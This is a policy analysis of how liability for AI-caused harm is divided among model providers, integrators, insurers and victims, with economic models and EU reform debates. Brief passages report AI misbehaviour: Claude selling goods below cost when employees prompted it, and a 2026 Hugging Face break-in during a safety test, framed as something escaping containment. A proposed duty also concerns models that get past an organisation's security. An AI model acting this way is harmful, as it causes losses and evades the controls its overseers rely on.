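Systematic evidence on these contracts is limited. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards and colleagues examined the terms of a range of generative AI providers in early 2023. They found that providers presented themselves as neutral platforms and passed much of the risk to users, although their own models generated the content. The contract analysis company TermScout reported in 2025 that 88% of AI suppliers capped their own liability while only 38% capped the customer's. Both studies show how companies allocate risk,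 but neither measured how often customers lost money and failed to recover it.

### When a customer's agent loses money

Banks have begun to take a similar position on AI agents that act on people's accounts. In October 2026, as it blocked outside agents from its accounts, JPMorgan warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called the agents "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", according to Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*. Michelle (2026), in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*, reports that other major American banks have issued similar warnings.

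The bank's position has some support in American law. Banks must normally refund a transfer the customer did not authorise, but a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it. It is unsettled whether this exception applies to software, which is not a person. A court could treat the company that runs the agent as the person given access.

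EU law also requires banks to refund most unauthorised payments, unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. But a customer who approves a foolish purchase suggested by an agent has probably authorised it, and would have to seek the money from the agent's supplier. The Product Liability Directive would not help, because it does not cover purely financial loss, and the supplier's standard terms may cap what it owes.

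Bad deals are a realistic risk even without a security breach. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the first version of Anthropic's vending machine experiment, run at its own office, in which Claude sold metal cubes below cost and offered steep discounts when employees prompted it to. Anthropic bore that loss. An ordinary user whose agent sold something too cheaply would have a contract with the buyer and perhaps no useful claim against anybody.

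JPMorgan still lets customers share data through approved "open banking" services, which do not require them to give an agent their password. According to Hong, the German company Scalable Capital lets customers connect AI assistants to its investment platform, but customers have to approve each trade and the assistants cannot withdraw money. Limiting what a mistaken agent can do seems better than arguing about losses afterwards, though requiring approval does not protect customers who approve trades without reading them.

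### Why insurers exclude AI

If a company cannot pass a loss to its supplier, it can try to insure against it, but getting that insurance has become less certain. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. The broadest applies to injury and property damage, so an insurer that adopted it could refuse to pay for a worker hurt by a plan that a language model wrote.

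Insurers worry more about many claims arriving at once than about the size of any one claim. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 robot makers, and each has a 1% chance per year of a €200,000 claim. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing €20 million, and will rarely see more than 130. If instead all the robots use the same model, and once in a century a bad update causes an accident at every company, the average cost is still €20 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and €2 billion in the year of the bad update. That year's claims could bankrupt the insurer even if its premiums cover the average cost.

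Some insurers, however, sell cover for underperforming AI. Munich Re has done so since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer a similar product in 2025. Specialised cover may suit a company that can document how it tests its models, but a small integrator without access to the provider's test results could find it harder to buy.

An insurance policy does not guarantee payment either. United Airlines is in a dispute with a cyber insurer over its losses from the CrowdStrike outage. The insurer argues that other parties have already fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

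These exclusions affect injured people as well as businesses. A disclaimer does not affect the warehouse worker's claim, but if the robot maker's insurance policy excludes the loss and the robot maker cannot pay the €200,000 itself, the worker may go unpaid.

### Which contract terms survive the Product Liability Directive?

The directive overrides contracts only in relation to the injured person, so a clause that has no effect on the worker's claim can still determine which company ends up paying.

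| Contract term | Effect on the injured worker's claim | Effect between the two companies |
|---|---|---|
| Software supplied "as is" | None | Removes most claims about quality |
| Liability cap | None | Limits what the robot maker can recover, if national law allows it |
| Ban on use in robots | Cannot exclude liability, but may affect whether the model was defective | May put the robot maker in breach of contract |
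| Indemnity from the customer | None | May make the robot maker repay what the model provider paid the worker |
| Right to replace the model | None, and it helps show that the provider kept control of the model | Makes it hard for the robot maker to object to an update |

A liability cap protects the model provider when the robot maker has paid the worker and tries to recover money from the provider. An indemnity matters when the worker claims from the provider instead. If the provider pays the worker €200,000 and a court holds it 40% responsible, it would normally recover the robot maker's 60% share, or €120,000. But if the robot maker had broken a ban on using the model in robots and had promised to indemnify the provider for banned uses, the provider could try to recover all €200,000, because liability caps often don't apply to indemnities.

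National law sets some limits on these clauses. German courts generally refuse to enforce standard terms that exclude liability for gross negligence, even between businesses. English courts can reject an unreasonable limit on liability in a company's standard terms, though many international supply contracts fall outside that rule. A model provider can also usually choose in its terms which country's law governs the contract, so German protections may not apply to a German robot maker.

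## How does dividing liability change the incentive to prevent harm?

A company that pays for only part of the harm it could prevent usually spends too little on preventing it. If a model provider and a robot maker share liability for an accident, each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. Insurance, joint liability, fault rules and contracts can each reduce this problem, but they all require someone to know enough about the companies' precautions or finances.

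### Why a partial share leads to too little care

Economists use "care" for anything that makes an accident less likely, such as testing an AI model on stacked crates. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), a company spends *x* on care, and the chance of an accident is *p(x)*. Each extra euro lowers that chance, but by less than the one before. If an accident causes harm *H*, the best level of care for society minimises the total cost of care and expected harm, *x + p(x)H*. At that level, the last euro of care prevents one euro of expected harm.

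Now suppose that several companies can spend money to prevent harm. Company *i* spends *xᵢ* and bears a share *sᵢ* of the harm, so it minimises *xᵢ + sᵢp(x)H*, where *p(x)* depends on every company's spending. It stops when one more euro would reduce its own liability by only one euro. Because it bears only *sᵢ* of each euro of harm, that euro would still prevent *1/sᵢ* euros of harm. A company with a quarter of the liability therefore stops when another euro would still prevent four euros of harm.

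*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies that check the work of AI agents. If each company bears less than the full social cost of a failure, they all check too little.

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analyses a similar problem among people who work together and share the proceeds. Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), set out the proof. A team member will do the efficient amount of work only if they receive the full value of what they add. Every member would need a 100% share of the output, but the shares can't add up to more than 100%, so no division gives every member the right incentive. Dividing compensation creates the same problem, because the companies together pay the victim *H*, and if one of them bears all of it, the others bear nothing.

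One solution is to make the provider and the robot maker each pay the full €2 million after a €2 million accident, which would give both the right incentive. The victim would receive €2 million and the state could keep the rest. A regulator's fine on top of compensation partly does this. But Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that Holmstrom's solution does not generally work when team members dislike risk. A small robot maker might well leave the market rather than accept this liability.

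### A thousand robot makers and one model

Suppose 1,000 robot makers build on the same model, and each faces a 1% chance per year of an accident that causes €2 million of harm. The expected harm is €20 million a year. For €2 million, the model provider can improve how the model handles stacked crates and cut the chance to 0.4%, which prevents €12 million of expected harm. The benefit to society far exceeds the cost, but the provider will make the fix only if it bears more than one sixth of the harm, so that its share of the €12 million exceeds €2 million. With a 10% share, it would save only €1.2 million and would not make the fix.

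One sixth is a low threshold because the fix costs so little for what it achieves. Two less cost-effective measures would also be worth taking. The provider could make a second fix that cuts the chance of harm by a further 0.15 percentage points, and each robot maker could cut it by 0.2 points by spending €3,000 on a check that rejects dangerous plans.

| Measure | Total yearly cost | Expected harm prevented | Share of the harm that makes it worthwhile |
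|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's first fix | €2 million | €12 million | More than 1/6 |
| Provider's second fix | €1.5 million | €3 million | More than 1/2 |
| Robot makers' checks | €3 million | €4 million | More than 3/4 |

No division of liability leads the provider to make both fixes and the robot makers to install their checks, because the provider would have to bear more than half of the liability and the robot makers more than three quarters. If the provider bears a fifth, it makes the first fix and the robot makers install their checks, but nobody makes the second fix.

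The robot makers could in principle pay for a fix themselves. If they bear 90% of the harm, the first fix saves each of them €10,800 a year. That does not justify one company spending €2 million, so at least 186 of them would have to share the cost, and up to 814 others would benefit without paying.

### When the integrator cannot pay

The calculation so far assumes that each company can pay what it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that those who cannot pay in full treat their liability as no larger than their assets, because they cannot lose more than they have. For example, someone with assets of $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000.

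Suppose the law makes robot makers liable for all the harm, but each has assets of only €500,000. The victim then bears the other €1.5 million. The check on plans now saves a robot maker 0.2% of €500,000, or €1,000 a year, so it will not spend €3,000 on it. The check would pay for itself only if the robot maker had assets of more than €1.5 million. The provider bears nothing and makes neither fix. Putting all the liability on a company that cannot pay is therefore worse for prevention than splitting it sensibly.

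Compulsory insurance would pay the victim, but it would restore the robot maker's incentive to take care only if the insurer can verify that a robot has the check. The insurer can then cut the premium by the €4,000 of expected harm that the check prevents, and the robot maker will install the check. Otherwise, the premium is the same with or without the check, so the robot maker has no financial reason to take care. It may then take less care than it did without insurance, when it risked losing its own assets. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same conclusion.

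Lawmakers could instead allow only robot makers with at least €2 million in assets into the market. This would restore the incentive to prevent harm and require only an audit of each firm's accounts, but it would exclude many firms that could easily pay for the €20,000 of harm they cause in an average year.

The law could also make the provider pay whatever the robot maker cannot. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) cites a 2005 paper by Hay and Spier, who found that such backup liability for manufacturers may be desirable when users have too little money. In the example, the provider would owe €1.5 million after each accident, or three quarters of the harm, and would make both fixes, but the robot makers would still not install their checks. To estimate its liability, the provider would also need to know roughly how much money its customers have.

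### Joint liability and recourse

Joint liability, as in the EU's Product Liability Directive, protects the victim, but a solvent company's incentive to take care depends on how much it pays after the liable parties settle recourse claims among themselves.

Recourse often fails for lack of evidence. Suppose a court would hold the provider 40% responsible, but victims always claim from the robot maker, which has only a 30% chance of proving that the model was defective. The provider then expects to bear 12% of the harm, so it does not make even the first fix.

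The provider has more reason to prevent harm if some robot makers are bankrupt. If one in ten can pay nothing, and their victims recover everything from the provider, the provider's expected share rises to about 21% (10% plus 12% of the other 90%), which is enough to justify the first fix. The carmakers that paid for Takata's air bags had a similar reason to worry about a supplier's finances. A provider might respond by improving its model or by refusing to sell to small robot makers.

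Joint liability can restore part of the provider's incentive, but not every company's at once, because their final shares of liability still add up to 100%. Courts also need to know how much each company contributed to the harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) lists "who owes what share" among the gaps that still need reform. Hilbert would grade responsibility by how specific each company's intentions were and how foreseeable the result was. This may be fair, but it could give a small share to a provider that never thought about robots, even if that provider could prevent the accidents most cheaply.

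Juries may also get the shares wrong. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) used mock jurors to study generative AI cases and describes blame shifting from the AI system to its user. If each defendant pays only its own share and the user has no money, the victim cannot collect the share that shifted to the user. The paper proposes joint liability among negligent deployers and users. Its results suggest jurors would be unlikely to find an innocent deployer at fault just so the victim gets paid.

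### Liability for fault

Holmstrom's problem arises because nobody can observe how much each team member contributed. If a court can observe how careful each company was, it can create a stronger incentive to prevent harm by making a company pay only if it was careless.

Suppose the court expects the provider to make both fixes and the robot makers to install their checks. If the provider skipped only the second fix, the chance of an accident would be 0.2% and it would owe an expected €4 million a year to save €1.5 million. A robot maker that skipped its check would owe €5,000 to save €3,000. So the provider and the robot makers all do what the court expects, even though nobody has divided the liability between them.

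A fault rule can also give a poor company a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. For example, a robot maker might have assets of €1 million and a 0.4% chance of an accident. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful, so the €3,000 check saves it only €2,000 in expected liability. Under a fault rule, the check frees it from liability and saves it €4,000. Shavell found the same pattern in his 1986 model, in which care takes effort but doesn't use up money. A reply, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability produces more care if care costs money. The fault rule still produces more care in this example because spending €3,000 barely reduces what the robot maker can pay in damages.

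The fault rule has two drawbacks. Even if everyone takes proper care, accidents still cause €1 million of harm a year, which the victims bear. And because companies do not pay for that harm, they may sell more robots than they would if they had to.

The larger difficulty is that the court must know which fixes were worth making and whether the provider made them. If victims have only a 30% chance of proving that the provider skipped the second fix, the provider expects to owe €1.2 million and saves money by skipping it. The provider also keeps most of the relevant records. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) points out that developers can design the record on which their later liability depends.

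Strict liability lets victims recover without proving carelessness. But Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that it can leave the people it protects worse off if the extra safety is worth less than the extra cost of insurance. This argument matters most when a product's buyers are also its likely victims, because they pay for the insurance through the price. It matters less for a warehouse worker injured by a robot, who did not buy it.

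### Contracts that move the loss

A contract can change the share of liability that the law gives a provider. If the provider's terms cap its liability at the €6,000 a robot maker pays each year, the provider bears at most 0.3% of a €2 million loss, and the first fix saves it €36,000. Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill that would treat frontier AI developers as manufacturers, partly because their contracts pass liability to companies with little ability to test the AI model.

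A contract can also restore the provider's incentive. If the robot makers bear all the harm, the first fix is worth €12,000 a year to each of them. A provider that could charge each one €3,000 more for the safer model would make the fix even if it had no liability.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this kind of bargain between one provider and several competing firms. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm separately. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. In one extension, the provider is liable and also negotiates over the firms' safety spending. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider then changes neither the amount of safety nor anyone's profit, because the provider raises its fees to cover what it expects to pay.

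This seems to contradict the basic model, but Tsoy finds that the provider may still spend too little on safety, because it pays for the fix before it negotiates and then captures only part of the benefit. A provider that can capture only 10% of the €12 million, or €1.2 million, will not spend €2 million on the fix, whoever is liable. The firms would collectively pay more, but they negotiate one at a time.

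In the model, creating new liability rather than moving existing liability has two opposing effects. It makes safety more valuable, but it also makes the product less profitable, which reduces the money available for safety. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the new cost better safety can avoid.

Tsoy's result holds only if companies can pay and customers know how safe the AI model is when they agree on the fee. The analysis also covers minor errors, not catastrophes, and assumes the competing firms are alike. These assumptions fit a group of large carmakers better than a small robot maker that has accepted standard terms.

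### When the customer cannot see how safe the model is

De Chiara and colleagues study the case where customers cannot observe how much the developer invests in accuracy. The customer is an expert, such as a doctor, who decides whether to use an AI system and whether to spend time checking its answer. A wrong answer that the expert misses can harm a third party, such as a patient.

If the expert bears all the liability, they have the right incentive to check, but the developer has no reason to invest in accuracy that customers cannot see. If the developer bears it, the developer invests in accuracy, but the expert may check too little. De Chiara and colleagues find that holding the expert liable is better only when checking is critical and liability makes the expert do it. Once the technology is accurate enough to use without checking, the developer should be liable.

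In this model, improving the AI or the experts can make outcomes worse. If the AI becomes somewhat more accurate, the expert may stop checking its output even though checking is still worthwhile. If experts become better at spotting errors, the developer may invest less in preventing those errors. The ambulance service that uses a call-ranking tool could face both problems. Dispatchers who rarely see a mistake, for example, have little reason to question the ranking.

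Courts could make the developer liable only if the expert checked properly. De Chiara and colleagues find that under this rule, the expert should bear all the liability in even fewer cases, but the court would need to verify what the expert did.

*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) also models an AI firm and a doctor. Under a US rule, the doctor can be liable if a tool works less well for disadvantaged patients and they receive the wrong treatment as a result. This liability affects how the firm designs the tool and how much doctors use it. Doctors can use the tool too much when liability is low, too little when liability is moderate, and too much again when it is high. At some levels of liability, the rule reduces access to AI for the disadvantaged patients it is meant to protect. The paper recommends combining liability with measures that govern use directly, such as audits.

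### Why safety rules and liability work better together

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better. Regulation has the advantage when companies may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, or when victims may not sue. Liability has the advantage when companies know more about their risks than the regulator does. Administrative cost, the fourth factor, tends to favour liability because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to check every company.

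A 1983 model shows why liability and regulation can be complements. The regulator does not know how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lenient for the most dangerous. Liability makes the dangerous companies do more than the minimum, so the regulator can lower the standard for everybody.

Shavell works through a case where an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the company. Under regulation alone, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care.

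| Company's assets | Chance that the victim sues | Best standard when liability also applies |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 |

In the last row, liability is too weak to make anyone exceed the standard, so it adds nothing. In the other two rows, combining the standard with liability works better than either alone. For robots, this would mean a modest compulsory check on every planner, while liability would encourage the makers of robots that lift heavy loads to do more.

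A regulator may also know about accidents that individual companies do not. For example, it might have seen reports from fifty robot makers that use the same model, while each maker knows only about its own accidents. A safety standard can make a company guard against a danger it underestimates, which liability cannot do.

### When a duty on one company weakens care by another

In an AI supply chain, a rule for one company can change what another does, unlike in Shavell's model, where companies act separately. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider that develops an AI model to a certain level of safety and an integrator that then improves it. It assumes that safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share, and that each extra step in safety costs more than the last.

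The table uses the simplest version of their model, with equal costs and an equal split of revenue. The units have no real-world meaning.

| Rule | Provider adds | Integrator adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Model must reach 0.5 and product must reach 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

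Without a rule, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Setting a minimum of 0.4 makes it less safe, because the provider knows that the integrator must reach 0.4 whatever happens. The provider therefore stops spending on safety and leaves all the work to the integrator. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard has this effect whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. A standard at or above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety, though it may still shift the work to the integrator.

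Placing duties on both companies avoids the problem, and in this case both earn more. They could have agreed to the same plan without a rule, but the integrator would then have gained by doing less than it promised. The rule makes that promise credible. Laufer argues in Fast Company Middle East that it is a mistake to ask which single company is best placed to prevent harm, because a rule for one company changes what the others do.

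Tsoy does not find this backfiring effect. In his analysis, a stricter standard for the firms never makes the provider spend less on safety, though a very strict one may lead firms to stop using the provider's AI model. He attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters most. Laufer and colleagues assume that the companies agree how to split the revenue before the provider does any safety work, so the provider cannot charge more for a safer model. Tsoy assumes that they bargain afterwards, when the provider can charge a higher fee for a safer model because it saves the firms money on compliance.

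Neither paper tests its predictions on real companies. If Tsoy is right about bargaining, regulating only integrators is most dangerous when they cannot tell a safer model from a less safe one, because they will not pay more for the safer one.

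## Which reforms would close which gaps?

No reform under discussion in Europe would close all four kinds of gap. Making claims easier to prove, or ensuring that somebody can pay, helps with compensation gaps. Closing information gaps requires duties between companies, and closing scope gaps requires lawmakers to cover something they previously left out. The EU considered and dropped one reform, the AI Liability Directive, which some members of the European Parliament (MEPs) want to revive.

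### What the AI Liability Directive would have done

The Commission proposed the directive in September 2022, together with the new Product Liability Directive. It concerned claims based on fault, in which the claimant must show that somebody was careless. It would have helped claimants with evidence in two ways.

One was a duty to disclose evidence, which someone who suspected that a high-risk system had harmed them could request from its provider or user. If the company refused and the claim was plausible, a court could order disclosure, even before the victim sued anyone. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume that the defendant had broken the duty of care in question.

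The other was a *presumption of causation*. A claimant normally has to prove that a company's carelessness affected the AI system's output, and that the output caused the damage. Under the directive, a court could presume that the carelessness affected the output if this was reasonably likely and the claimant had proved everything else. EU Law Analysis (2023) points out that the presumption covered all AI systems, whereas the disclosure rules covered only high-risk ones. For systems that were not high-risk, however, the court also had to find that causation was excessively difficult to prove.

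This would have helped the logistics firm with €50,000 of broken stock only modestly. Its claim was worth about €17,000, but experts' fees would come to €20,000. The presumption would have helped it prove only one point, that better testing would have revealed the problem. If the presumption raised the firm's chance of proving that from 70% to 90%, the claim would be worth about €22,000, slightly more than the fees. The firm could not have used the disclosure rules, because the planner is probably not high-risk.

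Rejected job applicants would have gained more, because recruitment tools count as high-risk and applicants could have asked a court to order disclosure of a tool's bias tests. CEPA's *Europe struggles to address AI liability* argues that discrimination and similar claims are usually low in value and hard to prove, and that a liability law could reduce the cost of proving them.

But the directive would have left most of the other gaps open. In the 2024 version, which the Council of the EU circulated to governments, the Commission wrote that the directive "does not create new liability claims", so losses that national law does not compensate would have stayed uncompensated. The directive also excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person decided to act on it, so it would not have helped somebody who followed a chatbot's bad medical tip. Its disclosure rules applied to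 providers and users of high-risk systems, not to the company that trained the model inside one. A study by Parliament's researchers recommended in September 2024 that the directive also cover general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the proposal.

### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes national diplomats as indifferent to the proposal. Some people also doubted that the EU needed the directive once the new product liability rules covered software.

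Parliament was also divided. Its consumer protection committee called the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* quotes a liberal MEP who said that "there is no known case" outside the existing law. She had a point, since national fault law can apply to almost any careless act. But victims don't bring claims that cost more to prove than they are worth, so the absence of cases is weak evidence that victims can recover.

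Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive in April 2025. Euronews (2025) reports that she wanted to apply the AI Act fully before proposing new rules, and that she disliked directives because each country implements them differently. Axel Voss, the German centre-right MEP who led Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that without the directive companies would face 27 national liability systems.

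Voss and Virkkunen were both describing advantages of a regulation, which applies directly in every EU country. The directive would have only partly solved Voss's problem, because each country would have kept its own definitions of fault and damage. Virkkunen's complaint about directives is a reason to choose a different legal instrument rather than to have no law. CEPS's *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025) proposed a regulation in the month the Commission announced its decision.

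Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal in court, but its Legal Affairs Committee voted overwhelmingly against doing so in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*).

### The dispute of October 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 revived the question. On 22 October MEPs debated global AI governance in Strasbourg, and much of the debate was about liability in the EU. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). She compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house.

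Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who helped lead Parliament's work on the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, answered that the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. She also argued that Europe cannot shape global rules while its developers fall behind American and Chinese competitors. Similarly, Jahangir notes that at a summit in Dublin the week before, Virkkunen repeatedly said the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

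Jozef Síkela, the commissioner who spoke in the debate, was less dismissive of the directive. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that he said the Commission had supported it but met "a big reluctance" among national governments. He added that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who was one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, does not think the Act is enough. According to Soares's summary of an interview earlier that month, Benifei argued that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims. He also argued that the withdrawal left victims having to prove fault and causation, which is especially hard when an AI system makes decisions autonomously.

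The parties are divided. Voss, from the same side of Parliament as Kokalari, proposed an international inspection regime with liability requirements. The liberals have also become more interested in the subject. Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) announces a seminar the group held in November on gaps in the laws that protect children online.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to a Politico report relayed by Stanciuc. This is a change of emphasis for OpenAI, which in April backed a state bill to limit liability, as Tech Newsday reported in *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. The company's September requests to lawmakers, published in Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026),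 included mandatory safety rules but no liability rule. How much Altman's idea would help victims depends heavily on whether it would add to their existing claims or replace them.

The stronger argument for a new act is that the new Product Liability Directive excludes some harms, such as companies' losses and purely financial damage. Van Sparrentak's example of an exploding charger is weaker, because the directive already treats software companies much like makers of chargers.

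Kokalari is right that nobody has yet seen the new rules in practice. A few years of judgments would show, for example, whether courts treat a chatbot's advice as a product or as information. But we will learn nothing new about the exclusions by waiting, because they are already in the text. Benifei's point about compensation is correct for the same reason, although the directive he wants to replace would have left most of those exclusions in place.

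Van Sparrentak's extension to testing would address a gap that the old proposal covered only indirectly. The July incident happened during a safety test, so the obvious objection is that a laboratory that must pay for whatever escapes from a test might run fewer tests, or run them outside Europe. The reply is that liability for harm to outsiders makes careless containment expensive rather than testing itself, and a company that released a dangerous model untested would probably owe more. An act could also protect companies from fines for problems they found and reported during tests, while leaving victims free to claim compensation.

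### Comparing the main options

| Reform | Gaps it would help to close | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A revived AI Liability Directive | Compensation gaps caused by problems of proof | Bankrupt companies, and losses that national law does not compensate |
| Strict liability for model providers | Compensation gaps, and scope gaps if the law names the excluded losses | Integrators' lack of information |
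| Information duties that suppliers cannot disclaim | Information gaps | Victims' claims, except by creating evidence |
| Supply-chain duties in machinery law | The hand-over gap for AI safety devices | The warehouse planner, unless lawmakers widen the scope |
| One party that answers to victims | Compensation gaps where nobody can tell who was responsible | Bankruptcy, unless that party must be insured |
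| Compulsory insurance or a fund | Compensation gaps caused by bankruptcy | Losses for which nobody is liable |
| Cooperation or merger of regulators | Hand-over gaps between authorities | Compensation |

### Strict liability for model providers

Under a stricter rule than the Product Liability Directive, victims would not have to prove a defect. The warehouse worker would win by showing that the model's plan caused the stack to fall, without comparing the new version with the old one or with any other model. Lawmakers could extend the same rule to business property and financial loss.

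Most American proposals reserve strict liability for disasters. The model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It applies if they cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. A single injury would not qualify, and the break-in at Hugging Face probably would not either. Porcaro, in *Advanced AI is ultrahazardous. Let's treat it that way*, would impose strict liability under the existing American rule on unusually dangerous activities, which courts have long applied to blasting with explosives. LawAI suggests considering strict liability for the malicious use of models with stolen or published parameters.

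Strict liability would probably require legislation, at least in America. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it under current law if they see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

In the example of 1,000 robot makers, a provider that had to pay for all the harm would make both of its fixes. To cover their cost and the remaining accidents, it would have to add about €8,500 a year to each customer's €6,000 fee. The increase is still much less than the €20,000 of expected harm per robot maker without the fixes. But the robot makers would have no reason to install their own checks.

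Model providers can object that they would be paying for other companies' mistakes, since they neither choose nor see most of the products built on their models. Lawmakers could answer this objection by letting the provider recover money from an integrator whose design caused the accident. The legal scholar Anat Lior, also quoted by Axios, says that the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that strict liability for companies that deploy agents will discourage the use of AI if they have no practical way to manage and insure the risk.

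That answer protects providers, but it brings back the argument about who caused the harm, now between the companies instead of with the victim. Mozilla (2025) proposes a milder baseline in which each company pays if it was at fault, with fault easier to prove and evidence easier to access. This seems a better fit for ordinary accidents, because the integrator keeps a reason to be careful. The argument for strict liability is stronger for catastrophes, where a court may never be able to reconstruct what went wrong.

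### Information duties that suppliers cannot disclaim

Lawmakers could delete the exception in Article 25 of the AI Act for companies that have ruled out high-risk use of their systems. They could also require every model provider to announce a new version before it replaces an old one, and to disclose known failures that could injure people, regardless of which uses the provider's terms forbid. Advance notice would have given the robot maker time to test the new planner on stacked crates.

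A provider can notify all its customers at little cost by sending them the same message, but helping each one individually would be expensive. If 1,000 robot makers could each demand one special test a year at €2,000 per test, the provider would owe €2 million of work annually. It would be more sensible for the industry to agree on one set of dangerous situations that providers must test, with the results published.

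A provider might reasonably object to doing safety work for customers who broke its terms. Lawmakers could address this by requiring providers to share only information they already have, which takes little effort. Trade secrets are a stronger reason for caution, although a provider can usually describe how a model fails without revealing how it was built.

A more basic limitation of a disclosure duty is that it cannot reveal risks nobody knows about. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge of risks is not passed on, and the duty addresses only one of them, secrecy. For the provider to learn of risks it has not noticed, integrators would also have to report faults to it, as the Cyber Resilience Act will require for security flaws. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funds, would keep the company that uses the AI primarily responsible, but would also regulate its suppliers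 according to their knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

OpenAI already accepts a narrow version of this idea. Lehane supports a legal duty to give an organisation prompt written notice when a model under development gets past the organisation's security and materially accesses its systems. That duty would not extend to telling integrators about a weakness.

### Supply-chain duties in machinery law

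The Commission could use the machinery rules it must write by August 2028 to close part of the hand-over gap. For any general-purpose model in a safety device, it could require manufacturers to hold the supplier's test results, a list of known failures and a written promise to give notice before updates.

This puts pressure on the provider through its customers, and small manufacturers are the most likely to be harmed. A large provider might decide that supplying a few makers of person detectors is not worth the trouble. Those firms would then lose access to the best models, while the provider would lose almost nothing. The Commission could reduce this risk by accepting an independent laboratory's tests in place of the supplier's. Parliament and the Council could address the problem more directly by amending the AI Act so that the duty to sign supplier agreements applies to machinery again.

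Neither change would have prevented the warehouse accident, because the planner is probably not high-risk. To cover the planner, lawmakers would also have to regulate AI whose failure could injure people, even when the machine needs no outside assessment. That rule would apply to many ordinary robots, and machine builders would oppose it. They could fairly ask for lighter duties, such as a notice period and a record of model versions, than those for a device whose sole purpose is safety.

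### One party that answers to victims

A victim who has to work out which of five companies caused an injury may give up. The law could name one company that always pays the victim first and then recovers what it can from the others. Britain has partly taken this approach for self-driving cars. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible. The study found both the new product liability rules and the withdrawn directive insufficient for the risks of such systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*.

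For the broken leg, this would change little. It would matter more for the rejected job applicants, whose claims are mainly against the employer.

Reed and colleagues argue that placing the whole regulatory burden on one party makes that party responsible for things it can neither know nor control. Their argument is about regulation, but it applies to liability too. If the law holds only the integrator liable, the integrator may have to pay for harm caused by a model it could not inspect, and the provider may take less care.

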